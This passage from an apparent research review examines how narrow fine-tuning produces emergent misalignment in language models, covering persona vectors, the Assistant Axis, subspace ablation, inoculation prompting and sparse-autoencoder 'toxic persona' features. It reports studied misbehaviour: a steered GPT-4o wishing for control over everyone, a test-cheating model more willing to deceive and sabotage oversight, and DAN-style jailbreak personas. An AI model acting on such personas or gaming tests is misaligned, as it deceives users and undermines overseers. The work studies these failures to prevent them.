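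The type of fine-tuning may matter too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5 models, LoRA training moved activations toward a misalignment direction, while updating all the weights moved them away from it. That direction came from fine-tuned models, not from prompts, and one of the misaligned LoRA checkpoints was also used to estimate it, which accounts for some of the LoRA models' agreement with it. Nghiem and colleagues found no such reversal in their seven-trait space, where the shifts from LoRA and full fine-tuning on harmful datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91.

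### Traits that steering could and could not bring out

Chen and colleagues began with only a few traits, which gives little evidence of how many traits have a usable direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the same method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They steered each model at increasing strengths and had a judge score the trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A steerable trait started below 70 and gained at least 10 points. An intractable trait started low and barely moved, or the method produced no vector for it.

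| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable, natural, intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable, natural, intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients as a clinician | 17 | 10, 6, 1 | 10, 6, 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 16, 3, 0 | 7, 7, 4 (and no vector for evil) |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 2, 6, 0 | 1, 7, 0 |
| Carrying out tasks as an agent | 9 | 0, 9, 0 | 0, 9, 0 |

Steering worked best on traits that post-training discourages, such as hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. It added almost nothing to traits such as resourcefulness, partly because a trait that already scores 90 can gain only 10 more points. The traits also interact. When Zeng and colleagues added two vectors at once in Qwen3-8B, both traits weakened in 40 of 171 pairs.

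The most useful case for comparing prompts with training is evil in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused whenever its system prompt contained the word "evil", so there were no evil answers to average into a persona vector. Zeng and colleagues instead built the vector from a public fine-tuned version of the model that no longer refused. When they added it to the original model, the evil score reached 62 at the best setting. So a model can respond to a direction that prompting it fails to reveal, and failing to find a persona vector through prompts doesn't show that fine-tuning would have to create a new direction. But scores varied enormously from answer to answer, and the experiment had no control with random vectors of the same size.

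That control matters because strong steering damages a model in ways that standard tests miss. Izawa and colleagues found that the text could become incoherent while scores on a broad knowledge test fell by at most half a percentage point for every trait except hallucination. If a judge scores only the trait, this breakdown can look like a change of character.

### Directions that form early in pretraining

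If prompts and training both select among existing characters, the directions should exist before post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues tested this in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) using OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its pretraining. They built vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in 17 of these versions. A model that has only been through pretraining doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex who wants to cause harm and asked what Alex would do with the wallet.

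The first usable vectors appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the recipe can't find them until the model can write coherent answers. Steering toward evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens of training text, while humor was still barely steerable at the end of pretraining. Vectors from early versions of the model also raised the traits in the final instruct model. Steering had modest effects in the pretrained model, raising the evil score by 10 to 13 points on average, from 1.6, across several ways of writing the character prompts.

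This is good evidence for the part of the persona selection model that says pretraining supplies the characters. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the experiment shows that directions found during pretraining still work after post-training, but not that a narrow fine-tune moves a model along them. The result also held less well in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, where evil vectors taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on the instruct version.

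Post-training did change how OLMo responded to the vectors. Steering with the same strength produced less evil and less sycophancy after the stage in which developers train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can therefore change how strongly a model reacts to a direction, which a projection does not measure, so two models with the same projection onto the evil vector could behave differently.

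The earliest vectors had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, but they still steered the final model. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one possible explanation. For a small push of strength $\alpha$ along $v$, the model's output changes approximately linearly:

$$o(v) \approx o_0 + \alpha J v$$

Here $o_0$ is the output without steering and $J$ is a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations at that layer. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ steers exactly as $v$ does:

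$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Whenever such a $v_0$ exists, infinitely many vectors have the same steering effect, and some of them have low cosine similarity with one another. The proof covers only small pushes at a single layer, and the equivalence may not hold for larger ones. Even so, a vector that steers a model successfully is not necessarily the direction that a prompt or a fine-tune uses, and low cosine similarity between a prompted and a trained shift does not necessarily mean that they affect behavior differently.

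### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait. The Assistant Axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, whatever it is moving toward. Lu and colleagues built it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from the 275 roles described earlier. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. A judge marked whether each answer played the role fully, partly or not at all, and they averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers that did. They did the same with neutral prompts, or none, to get the default Assistant. The axis is the default average minus the mean of the role vectors:

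$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} v_r$$

where $R$ is the set of fully played roles. The axis points in nearly the same direction as the main line along which the roles differ from one another, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. The Assistant sits close to one end of that line, near roles such as consultant and evaluator, with bards and ghosts toward the other. On the other main lines of difference, it falls nearer the middle.

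Prompting a model to play a role moves it along the axis, but some conversations also do this when nobody asks for a role. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns and no system prompt. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The messages that moved them most included emotional disclosures by the user and requests that the model reflect on its own workings.

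The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on the latest message. This counts somewhat against the idea that a model adds up evidence about its character over a whole conversation, although each message also reflects what came before it.

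Lu and colleagues also gave Qwen 3 32B a role and an unrelated question, then followed with a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Steering provides some evidence that position on the axis affects behavior. Pushing models toward the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training, and pushing them away made them more likely to claim a human life story.

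A model's position on the axis measures how far it has moved from the Assistant, but not which character has replaced it. An angel and a demon lie at about the same distance from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. A prompt and a fine-tune that move a model equally far from the Assistant may therefore be moving it toward different characters.

### A worse character or the wrong one

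In Lu and colleagues' conversations the weights stayed fixed. An exploratory study posted to an online forum applied the same measurements to models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and asked which of two changes causes emergent misalignment. Training could corrupt the roles, so that every character behaves worse. Or it could miscast the model, so that a bad character answers in situations where the Assistant used to. The rate of bad answers depends on both:

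$$P(\text{bad answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{bad answer}\mid r)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant gives a bad answer 1% of the time and a villain 60% of the time, and that the villain answers 2% of questions. The overall rate is then about 2%. If training makes the Assistant give bad answers 20% of the time, the rate rises to about 21%. If training instead leaves both characters unchanged but has the villain answer a third of the questions, the rate also rises to about 21%. Counting bad answers can't distinguish the two cases, so the study looked at how the role vectors moved.

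Most of the movement was a common shift, with every role moving in roughly the same direction. The researchers read this as a sign of corruption, but it may be a general effect of narrow training, because a fine-tuned model that stayed aligned also showed a common shift. The Assistant and the default character often moved further from the Assistant end of the original axis than the other roles did. Within each model family, misalignment rates were higher when this extra movement was larger. The extra movement fits miscasting and tracks misalignment better than the common shift does. However, the study had only three to five fine-tuned models per family, and only the Qwen family had enough for a meaningful significance test.

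The common shift also pointed toward the evil role in the Qwen models, but the study could not establish this in other model families. Pushing against the shift reduced misalignment across the Qwen family but not in Llama, where the shift did not line up with the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. On this evidence, training moves some models along the prompted evil direction, but perhaps not others.

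Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B one-line prompts for 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the resulting activations effectively spread over. After training on insecure code, the activations spread over fewer directions than in the original model or in a model trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers. In the forum study, by contrast, the roles spread over more directions in every fine-tuned model, including the controls. Costa and Vicente took activations at the last token of the prompt, in one very large model with a single training run per condition, while the forum study averaged over the words of the answers in much smaller models. Fine-tuning may make a model distinguish less between characters when it reads their descriptions, but still write answers that differ more.

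## Adding or removing a prompt-derived direction during training

If prompts and fine-tuning use the same internal structure, removing that structure during training should stop narrow fine-tuning from generalizing broadly, and adding it to the original model should produce broad misalignment without any training. Nadaf ran both experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using a structure extracted from prompted activations before any fine-tuning.

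### The same answer behind two system prompts

Nadaf has the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt. The model then reads that answer twice, once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once under a system prompt describing a writer who gives careful and helpful guidance. The answer's tokens are identical both times, so the difference in the residual stream over those tokens must come from the system prompt.

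Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) and at 24 of the model's 48 layers, which gives 288 difference vectors per domain. Nadaf then used a singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that capture as much of these vectors as possible, and kept the top four. These span the domain's rank-4 persona subspace.

If the model represents recklessness as a general character and not as separate facts about medicine or code, the four subspaces should resemble one another. Nadaf measured the overlap between two of them as

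$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\,\|U_a^{\top}U_b\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are the four directions of each subspace, and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces once their directions are matched up as closely as possible. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, the floor and a wall of a room are two-dimensional and share the line where they meet, which gives a cosine of 1. Their remaining directions are perpendicular, which gives a cosine of 0, so their overlap is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

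The average overlap across the six pairs of domains was 0.513, while two random rank-4 subspaces would overlap by 4/5120, or 0.00078, on average. The lowest overlap, between medicine and code, was still 0.479. That pair is important because insecure code is the original example of emergent misalignment, and health advice has little in common with code on the surface.

A random subspace is a weak baseline, though. When Nadaf repeated the extraction with contrasts of writing style, such as formal and casual, the style subspaces overlapped even more than the persona subspaces had, at 0.801, partly because formal writing is similar in every field. To check whether the persona subspace only captured style, Nadaf merged the four domains into one rank-8 subspace for persona and another for style, and these overlapped by 0.182. The persona subspace therefore lies mostly outside the style subspace,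 though a reckless persona also seems to change writing style somewhat.

### Removing the subspace and adding it

The extraction shows that the model registers a description of the writer. It doesn't show that the model would act on it. For the interventions, Nadaf built a separate version of the subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, every pass through the model replaced the residual stream $h$ at those layers with

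$$h \rightarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the subspace's directions. This is ablation of up to four directions at once. It also blocks the training signal that would otherwise flow back to earlier layers through those directions. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results show what the weights had learned without the subspace.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on 83 test questions. With the subspace removed during training, none of 2,100 answers from three training runs was misaligned, while removing a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the subspace also lowered the rate from 25.9% to 0.0% in fine-tuning on reckless advice about extreme sports. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was still only 0.024%. By contrast, Chen and colleagues had tried penalizing movement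 along a trait direction during training, and Nadaf notes that this failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

The subspace has a cosine similarity of about 0.57 with the Assistant Axis, so removing the subspace might have disrupted the assistant in general. Nadaf removed the Assistant direction from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and the rate was still 0.0%.

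Nadaf's random control is less demanding than it looks because four random directions carry almost none of the model's activity, while the persona subspace carries much more. Removing any four heavily used directions might have disrupted the fine-tuning. Nadaf did not test a control subspace that carried as much activity as the persona subspace, and drew the random subspace only once.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the subspace's strongest direction to the original model while it generated text. The strength $\alpha$ is a fraction of the residual stream's typical length at each layer.

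| Strength $\alpha$ | Misalignment rate with the persona direction | Misalignment rate with a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% |

At least 98% of answers stayed coherent at strengths up to 0.30, but fewer than 5% did at 0.50. The highest rate exceeds what fine-tuning produced, although its exact value depends on the scoring. For the same 700 answers, it is 58.3% if every answer counts equally and answers close to the training topics are included. The random direction had no effect at any of these strengths, so the conclusion does not depend on the scoring.

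This is the strongest evidence so far that the same internal directions causally control the effects of both prompting and fine-tuning. A direction that Nadaf found by changing only the system prompt can produce broad misalignment, and fine-tuning without the subspace did not produce it. We would have little reason to expect either result if prompting and fine-tuning worked through separate mechanisms.

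### What the removal leaves unexplained

Removing the subspace has much less effect once fine-tuning is over. When Nadaf removed it from a misaligned model during generation, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a 36% reduction (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace produced no reduction. Either the finished model has other ways of producing misaligned answers, or removing the subspace during generation is a weaker intervention than removing it throughout training. We can't tell which from Nadaf's data.

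In another experiment, Nadaf trained only the matrices that write each layer's output into the residual stream, and deleted from every weight update the part that would write into the subspace. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the deletion, so fine-tuning could produce the full effect without writing to the subspace directly. Keeping only the deleted part gave a rate of 11.5%, so writing to the subspace can also cause some misalignment.

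One possible explanation is that the trained layers write in other directions and later layers convert that signal into movement within the subspace. A prompt-derived direction would then show where the effects of fine-tuning end up, but not where fine-tuning makes its changes. This would fit the account that prompting and fine-tuning produce a shift along the same direction through different layers or attention heads. Nadaf's experiment can't confirm that, because it didn't compare the layers or heads that carry the two shifts.

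Editing the weights afterward did not work either. Nadaf removed the subspace from the output matrices of a misaligned model and then injected the persona direction to see how easily the behavior returned. It returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. Nadaf also extracted the persona subspace again after the edit, and about 97% of it lay inside the space the edit was supposed to clear.

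The most serious problem is that removing the subspace during training also removed the narrow behavior, reckless financial advice. After ordinary fine-tuning, 90.2% of the model's answers to financial questions were reckless in the way the training examples were, compared with 0.0% when the subspace was removed during training. If the model never learned to give reckless financial advice, it is unsurprising that recklessness did not spread to other subjects.

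This result is hard to interpret because Nadaf scored the narrow behavior on the same alignment scale as the broad behavior, so anything that makes all answers look aligned pushes both scores to zero. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless financial adviser is part of the broad disposition, so no intervention could remove one and keep the other. Another possibility, which a related experiment gives some support, is that the projection removed the model's capacity to represent any bad character. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from writing into a weight subspace shared by three misaligned models, the model lost more than half of its measured ability to depict a bad author on request. The same restriction on a random subspace had almost no effect.

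These results all come from one model at one size, fine-tuned with one method, LoRA. The subspace comes from a model that had already been post-trained, so Nadaf's results do not show whether pretraining created it.

### When fine-tuning uses the direction

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, by Drake and Eberstadt, suggests the choice of fine-tuning method matters a great deal. Their direction is a difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers, not between prompts, so it provides less evidence about prompting than Nadaf's subspace does. But it lets them test when a model relies on such a direction.

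Drake and Eberstadt first checked that the direction has a causal effect. They extracted it from one version of Qwen2.5-32B and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. They used two models because the pretraining-only model contained the direction but mostly became incoherent when they steered it along that direction. Across three training runs, adding the direction produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. A fourth run gave too few misaligned answers to estimate a direction. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight test questions, and a direction for sentiment did not reproduce it.

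Ablation had a larger effect. Fine-tuning the model on bad medical advice made 21.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not lower the rate either, so the misaligned models do not all depend on the same direction.

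The amount of misalignment produced by training on insecure code depended on the fine-tuning method. The 32B instruct model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA training and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison of adapter sizes, the rate fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter. Full fine-tuning shifted the model away from the misalignment direction whether the code was insecure or secure, so the shift is a general effect of the method rather than a response to harmful data.

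Drake and Eberstadt propose that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the specific skill of writing insecure code, so training instead shifts the model toward a character that would write it. To test this, they measured how the training loss, which fine-tuning reduces, changes when activations move toward the misalignment direction. In the original 32B model, this movement reduced the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction made almost no difference. After full fine-tuning, the slope was about −0.004, so the movement no longer helped. However, the slope on secure code was −0.37 in the original model, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code.

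The shortcut explanation also accounts for only some of the results. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, even though full fine-tuning has plenty of capacity. In the 7B and 14B models, LoRA training on insecure code never made much more than 2% of answers misaligned, whatever the rank. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the medical advice is already close to broad misalignment in the model's representations, while insecure code is farther away, but their direct measurements of that distance only weakly separated the two cases.

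### Removing a direction and steering away from it

Like Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt removed their direction during training. In the 32B model trained on insecure code with LoRA, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. Unlike in Nadaf's experiment, the model kept much of the narrow skill, writing insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random control. This suggests that a model can still learn the narrow task when such a direction is removed, though the comparison used one training run per condition.

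Subtracting a multiple of the direction at every training step had the opposite effect. In a 7B model trained on bad medical advice, it raised misalignment from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Random vectors of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

| Intervention during training | Model, method and data | No intervention | With intervention | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
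| Nadaf: removing a subspace derived from system prompts | 14B, LoRA, risky financial advice | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: removing a direction derived from misaligned answers | 32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.75% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Drake and Eberstadt: steering away from such a direction | 7B, full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |

Drake and Eberstadt's explanation for this seemingly paradoxical steering result is that training compensates for the push. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model sits at 0 along the misalignment direction and must reach 3 to fit the bad medical advice. Ordinary training changes the weights until they add 3. If the experimenter subtracts 4 throughout training, the weights have to add 7 to reach the same point. When the steering stops for testing, the model sits at 7 and is more misaligned than it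 would have been after ordinary training.

The same arithmetic explains a method that Chen and colleagues call preventative steering, which adds the persona vector during training. If the experimenter adds 3, the model already fits the data, so training doesn't need to move the weights along that direction. When the steering stops, the model returns to 0. Projection instead holds the position at 0 whatever the weights do. Changing the weights to write along the direction therefore doesn't improve the fit, and training has to fit the data some other way.

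Real training doesn't necessarily reach a fixed point along one direction. The three experiments in the table differ in model, data and fine-tuning method, as well as in the operation. Drake and Eberstadt warn that their steering result comes from a single small model. The arithmetic still gives a testable prediction about system prompts, which also move activations while the weights stay fixed. If a prompt can supply the same 3 units as the added vector, training with that prompt in place should teach the model less of the trait.

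### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested a method of this kind. The researchers added a short system prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, fine-tuned as usual, and then tested the model without the prompt. In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an inoculation prompt, the model also answered questions on other subjects in Spanish and capitals. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

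The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of cheating at assigned tasks, and on odd artistic tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behavior.

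The prompt has to describe the behavior to work. A prompt that told the model its code often contains subtle errors worked on the insecure-code data. A closely matched prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless trigger phrase, so the effect does not come simply from adding text to the training examples.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the system prompt said it was Bob, and in capitals when the prompt said it was Alice. They then fine-tuned the model on answers in capitalized Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" reduced how much Spanish the model learned about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at reducing capitalization. At least in Bob's case, a name that the model had learned to associate with a trait could replace an explicit instruction.

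Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation and measured the internal shift. They relabeled the insecure code as a security exercise that the user had requested, much like the educational control in the original emergent misalignment experiments. After LoRA training, the 32B instruct model had a misalignment rate of 0.0%, compared with 4.75% without the new framing. Movement along the misalignment direction fell almost to zero. The model also learned less of the narrow behavior, with the insecure share of its coherent code falling from about 28% to 10%.

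### Whether a prompt replaces part of the training

Inoculation suggests that a prompt and a change of weights can substitute for each other, because training changes the weights less when the prompt supplies the trait. The persona selection model explains this the same way it explains the educational control. If a system prompt instructs the model to insert security flaws, an honest assistant and a saboteur would both comply, so the example is weak evidence about which one the model should become.

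But a prompt could also reduce learning without using the same internal direction as training. Fine-tuning raises the probability $p$ that the model gives to each token of the training answer. The model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. For the correct token's score $z$, the usual training loss $L$ satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

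The pressure to raise a token's score during training is one minus the probability the model already gives that token. If the original model gives each token in an insecure line of code a probability of 0.05, the pressure is 0.95. If a system prompt has already raised that probability to 0.9, the pressure is only 0.1. The calculation doesn't involve a persona or a direction, so any prompt that makes the training answers more likely will weaken the pressure, however it works inside the model. In the Spanish experiment, for example, a model that already writes Spanish learns less about writing it, which can be explained without a theory of character.

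Nadaf has some evidence that the prompt changes what the model learns, not only how much. For questions unrelated to the training data, Nadaf paired a misaligned answer with an aligned answer of similar length and calculated whether the first step of fine-tuning would make the misaligned one relatively more likely. A prompt that made the bad training data unsurprising reduced this pull toward misalignment far more than a scrambled prompt of the same length. The difference remained after Nadaf corrected for the size of the training step. However, Nadaf did not continue these runs to see whether the final models were less misaligned. The first step is also an unreliable guide to the outcome, because harmless chat data had a stronger pull toward misaligned answers than insecure code did.

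The training data on artistic tastes is a better test of the two explanations, because liking bad recorder music isn't harmful. A prompt about malice doesn't obviously make such answers more likely, yet it prevented much of the misalignment that training on them caused. This fits the idea that the prompt supplies a broad shift of character that training would otherwise have to produce. But a malicious character might also be more likely to give strange answers of any kind, in which case the prompt would reduce the pressure on the model to change by making the training answers more likely.

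An inoculated model might also learn the trait but tie it to a certain kind of prompt. The inoculation prompt would then redirect the trained change instead of replacing it. Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models could still show the unwanted trait under some system prompts. For the insecure-code models, a prompt about writing code was enough to bring out broad misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt's finding that the activations barely moved along the misalignment direction doesn't exclude this explanation, since they would expect little movement on questions where the model behaves well.

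Nadaf's removal experiment is similarly ambiguous. The original assistant may normally sit toward the careful end of the persona subspace. Removing the subspace during training would take away that careful component, so the reckless examples would be less surprising and the weights would need to change less. The careful component would then return when Nadaf restored the subspace for testing. If so, the projection works partly as an inoculation, and the zero rates don't show that misalignment could only form through the subspace. Testing the fine-tuned model with the projection still on would help separate the two explanations, because a model that had learned to be reckless without the subspace should then behave recklessly.

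### How much the trained models have in common

Nadaf also compared three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each model, Nadaf measured how far fine-tuning had moved the residual stream, removed a component common to all three, and compared the directions of the remaining shifts. The sharing index, which works like a cosine, averaged 0.90 over 24 layers, far above the 0.11 for adapters with random contents. The three models therefore moved in similar directions, but this comparison did not include the prompt-derived subspace.

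Drake and Eberstadt found much less agreement between directions from different training sets. The raw cosine between their financial and sports directions was 0.57. Unrelated vectors can look similar because activations vary far more along some directions than others, so they rescaled the space to even out this variation. The cosine then fell to 0.04, and the highest for any pair was 0.27, between insecure code and medical advice. They conclude that the directions are only partly shared. Nadaf compared shifts from the original model, while Drake and Eberstadt compared misaligned answers with aligned ones. Nadaf's models also all used the same adapter recipe, which may have made them more alike.

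### The missing test with demonstrations

None of these experiments derived a direction from demonstrations. Nadaf used system prompts that describe a writer, Drake and Eberstadt used answers from misaligned models, and Tan and colleagues' inoculation prompts are instructions or descriptions. GPT-4.1's refusal in the Voldemort experiment suggests that demonstrations might not work the same way.

Nadaf's method could be adapted to fill the gap. Researchers could replace the two system prompts with reckless or careful example answers, keep the text that follows the same, and measure how much the resulting subspace overlaps with the one from instructions. They could also remove the instruction-derived subspace while a model reads reckless demonstrations. If the model still became broadly misaligned, that would show that demonstrations can cause misalignment without that subspace.

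## Sparse-autoencoder features for misaligned characters

Researchers have to choose a trait before they build a persona vector. A vector for evil can show how far training moved a model toward evil, but not whether the model moved further toward a trait nobody thought to measure. Sparse autoencoders allow a more open search because they supply many directions without anyone choosing a trait first.

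### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few parts. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then adds up the directions of the features that remain:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)\big),\qquad \hat h = b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

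Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b$ is a constant offset and $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $W_{\text{enc}}$, $b$ and the $d_i$ to bring $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible.

The autoencoder has many more features than the activation has entries, so many combinations could rebuild the same activation. The limit on $k$ forces it to use ones with few features. Suppose the feature directions in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (4, 3) is 4 times the first plus 3 times the second, and also 5 times the third. If only one feature may be active, the autoencoder uses the third.

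The features come without names. Researchers label each one by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and describing what those passages have in common, often with help from another language model. The label is an interpretation, because a feature that is active on a villain's dialogue might represent the villain, the violence or the style of writing.

### Comparing GPT-4o before and after bad training

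Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to find out what narrow fine-tuning changes inside GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026). They trained it on the middle layer of the pretraining-only version of GPT-4o because they expected the relevant representations to form in pretraining. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 can be active on any token.

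They fine-tuned the finished chat model on insecure code and on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then compared each fine-tuned model with the original in four steps:

1. They ran both models on the same 44 questions and averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, leaving out the system message.
2. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, $\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\text{before}}$. To get a stable ranking, they averaged the increase over nine misaligned models. The top 1,000 features became candidates.
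3. They steered the original model with each candidate at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the greatest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.
4. They read the pretraining passages and chats that activated the ten survivors most.

The third step matters because a feature's activation can rise after fine-tuning without affecting behavior. Steering toward the remaining features made GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

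The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth by size of increase. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. When they steered GPT-4o with this feature and offered the model one wish, the model asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

The rise in the toxic-persona feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set studied. This is partly to be expected, since the feature was picked out using a ranking based on some of the same misaligned models. The result also covers only one kind of bad behavior. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave a mix of misaligned and incoherent answers, and the feature was barely active in them.

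More surprisingly, the feature became more active before the model's answers became misaligned. Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in training sets of 6,000. Activation increased substantially when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was 0%. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. This model scored 0% on the misalignment questions too, but it was more deceptive than a control and more willing to sabotage oversight.

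Another experiment helps explain why training would strengthen such a feature. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the feature, without changing any weights, and measured the training loss. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Training can therefore fit bad examples by strengthening a character the model already has, which also brings out the character's other habits. Drake and Eberstadt ran a similar test with their misalignment direction, but the result was less clear because moving along it also reduced the loss on secure code.

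### The same features in prompted models

The toxic-persona feature also responds to prompts. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and 15,000 ordinary instructions. A judge model picked out the jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character for the model to adopt. The feature's peak activation is higher on a random persona jailbreak than on a random ordinary instruction 96% of the time. It is higher than on a random jailbreak of another kind, such as one that presents a harmful request as historical research, 93% of the time. So the feature responds more to requests to play a bad character than to harmful requests in general. In real chats, the three main sarcasm features among the ten were most active on instructions to be sarcastic and on the answers that followed.

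After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning, or AntiGPT and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which are characters from well-known jailbreak prompts.

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, at the last token before the answer begins. In Llama, one of the features that rose is most active on DAN prompts that ask for evil behavior, and another on AntiGPT prompts. But in Llama these features also rose substantially after training on good medical advice, which Arditi and Chen call surprising. Removing ten features that looked relevant to misalignment from each model significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate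 them.

The persona selection model would predict these overlaps, but they are only suggestive because nobody measured the prompted and trained shifts in the same way. Wang and colleagues averaged activations on ordinary questions for the fine-tuned models, but for the jailbreaks they took the peak activation on the prompt itself, whether or not the model went on to play the part. A feature that responds to descriptions of cruel characters would therefore activate on a prompt describing one, even if the model then refused. They also did not test whether a prompted model still plays a villain when the feature is removed. And since they selected features that rise after fine-tuning, their method would miss any that a villain prompt raises but fine-tuning does not.

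For a matched comparison, researchers could ask the same questions of the original model under a villain prompt and of the fine-tuned model without one, then compare the full lists of features that changed in each. A harmless prompt and a harmless fine-tune would serve as controls.

Costa and Vicente found a behavioral mismatch between prompting and fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 fill in their moral questionnaire while playing eight toxic characters. The characters scored low on care and fairness, even when their scores for loyalty, authority or purity reached the top of the scale. None of them matched the pattern of scores from the same model after fine-tuning on insecure code. Eight characters are a small sample, and insecure code may be an unusual case, because it also stood out from the other training sets in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

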